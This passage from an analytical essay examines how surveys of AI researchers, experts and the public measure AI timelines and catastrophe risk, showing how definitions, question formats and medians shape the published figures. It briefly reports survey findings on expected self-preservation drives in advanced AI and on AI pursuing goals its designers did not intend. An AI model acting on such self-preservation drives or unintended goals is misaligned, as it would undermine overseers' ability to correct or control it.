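People who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people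 who think the risks are overstated have little reason to study them.

Two further results count against Field's explanation. Participants' views barely changed after they read a short text partway through the survey, whether it was an argument about AI risk or a news article that did not mention AGI. Also, 51% of participants expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, but far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, so evidently many of them had the idea without being familiar with the term.

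The sample is also small and may be unrepresentative. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and most of them came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended. The published percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would mean only eight were safety researchers. Their average answers were often far from everyone else's, but replacing one or two of these researchers with others could have shifted the averages noticeably.

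Still, the two pictures help explain why experts misunderstand each other about risk. One participant complained that people imagine a rogue AI when the real danger is slow damage to society, such as fake news and rising inequality. Another thought the biggest misconception was that those who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. If both gave a p(doom) of 10%, they would be forecasting different events caused by different kinds of AI.

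### What has to happen for it to count as doom

Researchers' definitions of an AI catastrophe differ enormously in scale. In the conditional trees study, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In spring 2026, LEAP's researchers asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. At that threshold, more than 800 million people would die and over seven billion would survive.

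NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a survey of 272 experts that set a far lower bar, defining a catastrophe as mass casualties or losses of more than $100 billion. A single bad hurricane can cost that much. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause such a catastrophe by 2030. Hubinger's "more than 10%" referred to the death of every human being, so the higher figure in the survey doesn't show that the 272 experts were more worried.

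The most quoted figure, from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, combines two outcomes. The main question was about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An answer of 10% could mean 1% for extinction and 9% for disempowerment, or the reverse. "Disempowerment" could also describe either people who live comfortably under machines that make all the decisions or people who live in misery.

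People tend to leave out this second outcome when they repeat the number. The median answer in the 2024 round was 10%, and Portfolio warns that this is not the chance of extinction alone. But in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, says the median researcher gives about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it. Scher leaves out disempowerment and adds a condition that was not in the question.

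Conditions like that can greatly change the event being forecast, because they exclude futures in which people stop in time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that reused a question put to AI researchers in 2023, with a few words added about AI development going "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. Most of that difference may have other causes. People who go to an evening about existential risk are likely to be worried already, the audience chose from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can tell how much the condition contributed.

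Grace and colleagues varied the event more carefully, by giving different versions of the question to randomly chosen participants. One version covered extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and another covered only cases in which people fail to control advanced AI. The second event is narrower, so it cannot be more likely, but its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the first.

Answers to the two versions were closer than their medians. In the narrow version 51% of participants gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% in the broad version. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. The same effect exaggerates the change between rounds. From 2023 to 2024 the median for the broad version doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

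### The missing time limit

The broad version also had no deadline, and neither do many statements of p(doom). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which leaves open what would happen and by when.

A listener cannot convert a forecaster's probability of catastrophe in the next ten years into a probability by 2100, or the reverse, without knowing how the forecaster spreads the risk over time. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance in the next ten years would grow to about 54% by 2100, and a 10% chance by 2100 would mean about 1.4% in the next ten years. But most people who worry about AI do not expect a constant risk. Someone who expects AGI by 2030, and thinks the danger lies in the first few years after it, might give 10% for the next decade and 11% for all time.

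Even researchers who agree on a time frame may have different dangers in mind. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten respondents to the Cybernews poll saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. When Cybernews asked about the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose people misusing AI, for example for cyberattacks or biological weapons, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. A method of keeping AI under its developers' control would reduce the third risk but might do little about the other two.

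### What the public hears

Polls of the public often describe risk in words, while surveys of researchers use percentages. In September 2026 the polling company Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries about the risk that AI destroys humanity. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, says that between 55% and 65% in each country called this almost inevitable, a substantial risk or a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

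These answers do not show what respondents pictured. "Moderate risk" might mean 30% to one person and 1% to another who thinks even that is too high when everyone's life is at stake. "Destroyed" might mean that every person dies, or that life as people know it ends. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the AI researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. But that is a guess about the public, and AI researchers do not agree on the terms either. Open interviews like those that exposed the confusion over "100-year floods" would be a better way to find out what people mean by "superintelligence" or "existential risk".

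### Fixed or open definitions

The strongest reason to fix a definition is to let people check the forecast later. Lee notes that Benaich's team grades its own predictions every year, and that it marked two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The team requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so it has already come true by Huang's standard, while Legg, who called such announcements premature, could reasonably mark it wrong.

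A test score is not enough on its own, because it can depend on how the testers run the test. AGI Society gives the example of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between requests. A forecast that AI would score above 90% on this benchmark would therefore be right or wrong depending on the software used, which few forecasters would think to specify. LEAP avoids having to specify every such detail by letting a panel decide whether AGI exists, but forecasters then partly have to predict the panel's opinions.

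A precise definition can also specify an event other than the one that matters. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results objected that HLMI and FAOL dates are a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous, because AI could kill everybody before it reached either milestone. For example, a system might be able to design a deadly virus but still be worse than people at plumbing. Policymakers who planned around the date for "every task" could prepare far too late.

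The case for leaving terms open at first is stronger in interviews. Because the New Zealand team did not tell people what uncertainty was, it learned that they traced it to funding and politics. Field's team kept its description of AI that automates research broad to avoid leading participants. But an open term helps only if the interviewer then asks what the person meant by it, because otherwise the answers are as hard to compare as "AGI 2027" and LEAP's 2050.

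Interviewers and survey designers can get most of the benefits of both open and fixed definitions by first asking what a person means by a term, then asking for forecasts of several defined events. This works best if each person answers all the questions. No participant in the 2023 survey had to give dates for both HLMI and FAOL, so nobody had to notice that the two might conflict. A follow-up could ask each person for both dates and ask anyone who put FAOL decades after HLMI to explain why. Someone who answered that companies are slow to replace their staff would have misread the question, while someone who answered that a job is more than its tasks would have a view about work that neither definition allows for.

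## How the form of a question changes the answer

Researchers can define HLMI or extinction the same way for two groups of similar people and still get very different forecasts, depending on whether they ask for a date or a probability, or for a percentage or odds.

### A year or a probability

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two formats for every question about timing. Half saw three probabilities and said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach each one. The other half saw three periods and gave the chance that HLMI would exist by the end of each. A person with a clear probability distribution in mind could use it to answer in either format.

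Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any processing:

| Asked for years | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

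Respondents asked for a year typically expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years. Those asked for a probability put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, and reached 50% at 40 years. Combining the answers within each format put the 50% point 17 years away (2040) in the year format and 34 years away (2057) in the probability format.

This gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, because even the format that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than both formats combined had given in 2022. But the published date of 2047 combines the two formats, so it depends partly on the team's decision to split participants evenly between them. If more participants had got the year format, the date would have been earlier, even if their views were the same.

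The same thing happens with narrower milestones. Respondents asked for the chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of those asked instead for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern in the 2016 survey and in its trial runs with paid online workers on Mechanical Turk. AI Impacts does not know which format is more reliable.

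The effect also complicates comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 only for years, and the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. Some of this gap may come from differences in method rather than greater caution among experts. The 2016 figure includes answers in the probability format, which tend to be later, and Müller and Bostrom used a definition of HLMI that was easier to satisfy.

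Nobody has established why the formats give different answers, but some people clearly misread the question. Grace and colleagues excluded answers from 206 participants, about one in thirteen, because they gave a milestone a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Some of these people had probably divided 100% among the three dates instead of giving cumulative probabilities. The team removed answers that added up to 100% if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. But someone who answered 20%, 30% and 50%, and never gave falling probabilities, would have stayed in. If that person meant that HLMI was certain by the last date, the analysis recorded only a 50% chance, which makes the forecast too late. Such mistakes could explain part of the gap, though it would take many of them to double the time to HLMI.

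### From three answers to a published date

Nobody can average "20 years" with "30%", so the team first turned each person's three answers into a curve that gives the chance of HLMI by every future year. They used gamma distributions, a family of curves that start at zero and climb smoothly towards 100%. Two numbers determine a gamma curve. One sets its shape and the other stretches it over a longer or shorter time. For each person, a computer looked for the two numbers that made this sum as small as possible:

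(p₁ − g₁)² + (p₂ − g₂)² + (p₃ − g₃)²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities in the person's answers, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the curve's values at the same dates.

The median answers in the year format were a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50, and a gamma curve can come within two percentage points of all three. But a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot match every set of three points, and some of the fits are bad. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave a 90% chance after 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance that the milestone would take longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. This can happen because the fitting minimizes the sum of squared errors, in which a miss of ten percentage points counts equally at 90% and at 50%, even though at 90% it can remove nearly all of a person's doubt.

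The team then averaged everybody's curves, year by year. If three people's curves put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the combined curve puts it at 40%. The headline date is the year the combined curve reaches 50%.

Averaging the years would not have worked, because some participants answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. The average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, and four such answers among the 875 people in the year format would be enough to produce that figure. An average of probabilities is much less sensitive, since one person can move it by at most 100 percentage points divided by the number of participants.

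Adamczewski reran the analysis with curves that pass through all three points, and with a formula that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. Neither change made much difference to the combined curve. Adamczewski also took the median of the curves instead of the mean, but had very little confidence that this was an improvement. In the example above, the median would give 20% for 2040. The gap between the formats therefore comes from the answers, and it appears in the raw medians of 20 and 40 years.

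The two formats do not always produce different dates. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would be able to perceive and feel things from its own point of view. They split respondents between the formats and fitted a curve to each person's answers. The median dates from the two formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.88).

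The raw answers were less alike than this suggests. AI researchers asked to name the year with a 90% chance typically chose 2100, but those asked for the probability by 2100 typically gave 70%. Members of the public typically chose 2075 for a 90% chance when naming years, but gave only 60% by 2100 when asked for a probability. For the near future, the difference was reversed. The public gave a 30% chance by 2034 when asked for a probability, but the years they named were 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50%, which implies somewhat less than 30% by 2034. The probability format seems to have produced a flatter curve. A flat curve and a steep one can cross near 50%, so a test that compares only medians would not detect the difference.

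When Dreksler and colleagues asked people for a year, they also did not allow "never" as an answer. When they asked separately for the chance that AI would never have such experiences, the public's median answer was 25%. Anyone who gives "never" a 25% chance cannot expect the probability to reach 90% in any year, but the survey required them to name a year when it would.

### Percentages and odds

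The format of the question changed the forecast number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a factor of two, and it can change estimates of very small risks by a factor of several hundred thousand.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters. Alongside the tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. According to Williams, they were largely from the UK and the US. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X". This time they first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

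The Institute's report on the tournament gives these medians:

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

These answers have very different implications for an official deciding how much to spend on prevention. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

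Whether the public seems more or less worried than the specialists depends on the format. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% when given as a percentage, but 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters' figure when given as odds.

It is tempting to say that people give lower estimates when they answer in odds. The experiment cannot show this, because the Institute changed the unit and added the examples at the same time. Two of the four possible combinations are missing:

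| Risk of extinction from AI | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Not asked |
| "1 in X" | Not asked | 1 in 30 million |

Either change could explain most of the difference in answers. People usually see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election result, and they tend to answer in whole numbers. To express 1 in 30 million as a percentage, they would have to type 0.0000033%. In the odds format they only have to add zeros, and each zero makes the risk ten times smaller. People also know odds like these from lotteries, so the unit alone might make them think of tiny chances.

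The examples could have had the same effect without any change of unit. A person who feels that extinction is less likely than being killed by lightning learns from the list that their answer should be below 1 in 300,000. If they also think it less likely than a given baby growing up to be president, their answer should be below 1 in 10 million, as both medians were. The results don't show whether the examples led people to small numbers they would never have thought of, or helped them understand small numbers well enough to express what they already believed.

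To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to all four combinations. They should also vary the examples, since a list containing a die roll (1 in 6) and other common events might pull answers up. The people in the follow-up were also answering for the second time, and some may have reconsidered in between. Even a complete experiment would show only what moves the answers, not whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, made a similar point about the whole tournament in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024): "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

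### A share of people reported as a probability

Sometimes researchers ask a clear question but report the answer as if they had asked a different one. In 2025, LEAP's researchers described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The researchers then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, say each scenario best matched what had happened.

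The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. But a share of voters is not a probability. Three invented forecasters show the difference:

| Forecaster | What they expect in 2030 | Average share choosing "rapid" | Chance that most panelists choose "rapid" |
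|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 30% of panelists will certainly choose it | 30% | 0% |
| Eli | A 40% chance that 60% choose it, and a 60% chance that 10% do | 30% | 40% |
| Fay | A 30% chance that everybody chooses it, and a 70% chance that nobody does | 30% | 30% |

All three can answer "30%" to LEAP's question. The Institute would then have reported that each saw a 30% chance of rapid progress. That is accurate only for Fay, who expects the panel to be unanimous whatever happens. Dana, for example, is sure that most of the panel will not call progress rapid.

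The question also didn't specify whether panelists should give their average or their most likely share. Eli's average is 30%, but he thinks the most likely result is 10% and could reasonably report that instead. Fay's most likely result is 0%. If some panelists gave averages and others gave their most likely result, the 23% mixes two kinds of answer.

A critic's forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), uses an election to show how a forecast share differs from a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning. In the comments, the critic added the example of a question about what share of volcanologists will agree in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree one way or the other, so a person who thinks an eruption slightly more likely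 than not should guess 100%, and a person who thinks it slightly less likely should guess 0%, even though both think the probability of an eruption is near 50%.

One of the LEAP report's authors defended the choice in reply, arguing that no fact about the world can settle which of the three scenarios matches it best, but a vote of the panel can, so the Institute can reward people who predict the vote well. This is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it does not make a predicted share of the vote a probability. The Institute accepted the correction, and by 2 December 2025 its report stated that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The critic gave much of the credit to another forum writer, titotal, who explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

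The new wording is accurate, but readers can no longer learn from it how likely the experts think rapid progress is. The Institute could have found this out by asking panelists for the chance that more than half of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. Its spring 2026 question about AGI had this form, and panelists could answer with an ordinary probability.

A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that researchers also ask people to predict other people's answers as a way to get more honest replies on sensitive subjects. For example, an employee of an AI company who would rather not contradict the chief executive in public can still predict that 60% of the panel will call progress slow.

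*A major flaw* began with a separate complaint, that the list of scenarios had no option in which AI barely improved. The critic thought this could push answers towards faster progress by suggesting what counts as slow. The report's author replied that the "best match" wording let the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Finding out whether the list changed the forecasts would require a second version of the question with a different lowest scenario.

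### When 50% means "I don't know"

A survey can also record a probability from someone who was not trying to give one. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found that people often answer 50% to mean "fifty-fifty, who knows?" In a chart of many people's answers, this produces a spike at 50%, the "fifty-fifty blip".

The spike at 50% matters most for unlikely events. Suppose 80 people out of 100 think there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The average is 11.6%, almost six times the 2% given by everyone with an opinion. The median is still 2%, which is one reason to prefer it here. But if most people had no idea and wrote 50%, the median would be 50% as well.

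Two results in the AI surveys are hard to interpret because an answer near the middle of the scale can be either a considered estimate or a sign that the person was unsure. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether it is broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance" in both 2022 and 2023. Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it is that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. The median was 60% in both groups, which the team took as a sign that people were unsure. That may be right, but some respondents may have thought hard about the question and concluded that the chance is 60%.

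"Don't know" answers could also help explain why the probability format gave flatter curves in that survey. Respondents who don't know can write something near 50% for both 2034 and 2100, which raises the estimate for the earlier date and lowers it for the later one. In the year format, the researchers set the probability at 50%, so respondents can't use that number to express ignorance. This explanation is untested, and it fits the HLMI results less well because the median chance within ten years was only 10%.

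Survey designers can reduce the problem by offering a "don't know" box, or by asking everyone who answers 50% whether they mean that both outcomes are equally likely. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) presented someone else's probability judgments in words, numbers or both. The fifty-fifty blip was weaker when the presentation included numbers. But interpreting someone else's judgment is easier than producing a forecast of one's own.

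### Whether people have a number to distort

The form of a question may change the answer because most people have no probability of extinction in mind until somebody asks for one, and then make one up from whatever is available, including the question's units and examples. Or they may already have a fairly definite belief, which a badly designed question distorts.

Which explanation is right affects what a better question format can achieve. If questions distort beliefs, researchers can look for a format that distorts them less. If people have no definite belief, a better format will make their answers more consistent, but not more accurate as reports of what they believe.

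The XPT follow-up is strong evidence that many members of the public had no particular probability in mind, since the answer could come out as either 2% or 1 in 30 million depending on the questionnaire. The same may often be true of AI researchers. Only 7.6% of those in the 2023 survey had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, and Grace and colleagues estimate that the median participant spent 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire. Adamczewski remarks that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

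But the answers are not arbitrary either. The probability format gave later dates for HLMI in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though this is weak evidence on its own, since people who make up an answer on the spot may all do it in the same way. The comparison between risks is stronger evidence. The public's median for extinction from AI was 40% of its median for extinction from all causes when people answered in percentages (2% out of 5%), and 50% when they answered in odds. The estimated risk was more than half a million times smaller in odds, but AI's share of it changed little. These shares are ratios of medians, so they need not match any individual's view.

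The most plausible account is that people hold comparative views, such as that AI is one of the main threats to human survival or that HLMI is closer than it seemed last year, but attach no number to them until a question provides a scale. If so, repeated surveys that keep the same format can measure changes of opinion reasonably well, even when the format mostly determines the level of the answers. The 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast from 2022 to 2023 would then be better evidence of opinion than the 2047 date itself.

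As with HLMI and FAOL, a direct test would be to ask the same person both versions of the question, then ask about any conflict between the answers. People with a real belief should be able to choose between their two answers and make the same choice a month later.

### Whether experts are less affected

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that question format probably affected the XPT's expert forecasters less than the public, because most already held considered views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues similarly suggest that AI researchers' technical knowledge and quantitative training may prevent very large swings in their answers.

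The 2023 survey gives some support for this, since its four differently worded questions about extremely bad outcomes all had medians of 5% or 10%. But all four asked for a percentage, so they do not test the change that had such a large effect on the public. Even Carlsmith's unstable best guess varied only about tenfold, far less than the factor of 600,000.

In the 2023 survey, experts who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. If inexperience with small probabilities inflated experts' estimates, those who had thought more should have given lower ones. However, people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject, so this is weak evidence that thinking more raises the estimate.

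The form of a question affects even experts' forecasts of AI timelines. The researchers whose answers differed by a factor of two between formats had all published at leading AI conferences, and their dates moved by decades more when the question mentioned occupations instead of tasks.

Nobody has published a test of the odds format on experts. Even an effect hundreds of times smaller than the one on the public would greatly change their forecasts. AI experts in the XPT gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and a 1,000-fold reduction would make that about 1 in 33,000. The LEAP author who replied to *A major flaw* said that the panel would include experiments on question format. The most useful one would randomly assign experts to percentages or odds, with and without examples.

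## Uncertainty within one forecaster and disagreement between forecasters

Within-person uncertainty is the spread of one person's own probability distribution, and between-person disagreement is the distance between different people's central forecasts. Either could produce a group whose AGI forecasts span 2030 to 2070. Every member might be unsure, with a distribution that covers all forty years, or half might be confident of a date near 2030 and the other half of one near 2070. AGI in 2050 would surprise everybody in the second case but nobody in the first.

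### Splitting the spread in two

Statisticians measure spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in years again. Imagine picking one forecaster at random and then drawing a year at random from that person's distribution. The variance of the year you end up with has two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

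In symbols, with Y for the year and I for the forecaster, Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I]).

If one forecaster has a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 5 years, and another has a mean of 2055 and a standard deviation of 10 years, their variances are 25 and 100, which average 62.5. Their means each lie 10 years from the midpoint, 2045, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 162.5, and disagreement makes up 62% of it. The total standard deviation is about 12.7 years.

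If the two forecasters talked until they both had a mean of 2045, but neither became more certain, the total variance would fall to 62.5 and the standard deviation to 7.9 years. Agreement would remove only the variance that comes from the difference between their means. The formula also requires every forecaster to have a mean, and a person who gives "never" some probability has no mean year. It is easier to apply to forecasts of amounts, such as a test score or a share of the economy.

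### How LEAP measures both parts

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, applied this formula to LEAP's first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answered the same questions. Each monthly survey has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes.

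When a question asks for an amount, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI, each panelist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. For the 25th percentile, the scoring rule penalizes an answer that is one point too high three times as much as an answer that is one point too low. For the 75th percentile, the penalties are reversed. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the percentiles they believe, and gain nothing by narrowing the range.

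Murphy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and mixed all the curves together. Across all questions of this kind, within-person uncertainty made up 49% of the variance in the experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts made up the other 51%. The standard deviation for the whole panel was therefore about 1.4 times that of a typical member. Consulting a single expert would reveal only about half of the variance, even if that expert reported their uncertainty fully.

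The balance varied with the question:

| Forecast | Within-person | Between-person |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 65% | 35% |
| The same, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of new US drugs that AI helped discover, 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| The same, 2040 | 48% | 52% |

The figures are approximate because each person's stated range covers only half of their probability. How the other half is spread is a guess based on the fitted curve, and variance depends heavily on it. The even split may also not hold for forecasts of the date of AGI or the chance of extinction, since none of the questions covered either.

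The balance between forecasters' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other varies across economic forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts about the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Within-person uncertainty made up about 84% of the variance in forecasts of economic growth in 2030, but only 48% for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050. The experts mostly agreed that near-term growth is hard to predict, but they disagreed much more about labour force participation in 2050.

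The three scenarios also show how much of the variance came from uncertainty about how fast AI will improve. For growth in 2030, the difference between the rapid-progress scenario and the other two accounted for only about 5%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so agreeing on AI timelines would not resolve most of their disagreement.

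Both studies found that forecasts differ far more within a profession than between professions, so knowing an expert's profession would not help much to predict their forecast.

### What a median leaves out

LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 60% that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The median alone doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. A quarter of them put the probability above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

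For amounts, the median hides both kinds of spread. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030, and Murphy and colleagues give three ranges to go with that figure:

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 9% to 28% | A typical expert's own uncertainty: the median 25th percentile and the median 75th percentile |
| 9% to 30% | Disagreement: the middle half of the experts' central forecasts |
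| 7.3% to 34.6% | Both together: the middle half of the mixed distribution |

The first two ranges are almost the same by coincidence. If all the experts had given 18% as their central forecast, the second range would have shrunk to a point, but the first could have stayed the same. LEAP's charts show bands of experts' central forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues warn that these are not confidence intervals. A narrow band means that the experts agree, but they can agree even when they don't know very much.

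The mixed distribution is a good description of what the panel believes, but it is not necessarily the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that when well-calibrated forecasters disagree, a mixture of their distributions is no longer well calibrated. Readers who want a prediction may do better with another way of combining the answers.

The distinction also affects what an official can do next. If every expert is unsure, the official can fund research or prepare for several outcomes. If the experts are confident but disagree, some are already closer to the truth than others, and it is worth finding out what those experts know or assume that the rest do not.

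### Reading LEAP's AGI forecast

The headline year in LEAP's spring 2026 forecast of AGI, 2050, applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chance by each date:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
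| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, halfway between its figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly between those years, that happens in about 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

This calculation treats the group's medians as if they belonged to one person. The median of several products can be quite different from the product of the medians, as three invented experts show:

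| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Hugo | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Ines | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **20%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, twice the true median of 20%. The example is extreme, but only the individual answers can show how far off the real figure is. The Institute could avoid this error by multiplying each panelist's answers together before taking the median.

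If the Institute followed LEAP's usual method, the quartiles of 2039 and 2065 are the medians of the experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles, so they show how unsure a typical expert is but not how much the experts disagree. A range that included both would probably be wider than 26 years.

Forecasters are also predicting the panel's verdict, which may differ from the truth. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* gives an example using LEAP's scenario question. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance. They expect the panel to call progress rapid 90% of the time if it is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. They should then give a "rapid" verdict a 36% chance (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2), well above the 23% they give rapid progress itself. For AGI, the error could go either way, because a future panel might be too easily impressed or too slow to agree.

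### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

Disagreement is much larger for risk. The XPT, held in 2022, produced these medians for human extinction caused by AI:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups' estimates were closest, in relative terms, for the longest horizon. Forecasters differed more within each group than the groups differed from each other. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Some of that range probably reflects how hard people find it to express tiny probabilities, as the Institute's experiment with odds suggests.

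In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out why people disagreed. According to the Institute's summary, the project brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify why they disagree. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

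| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even these small movements are weak evidence of persuasion, since many participants said that the arguments in the project had not caused their changes.

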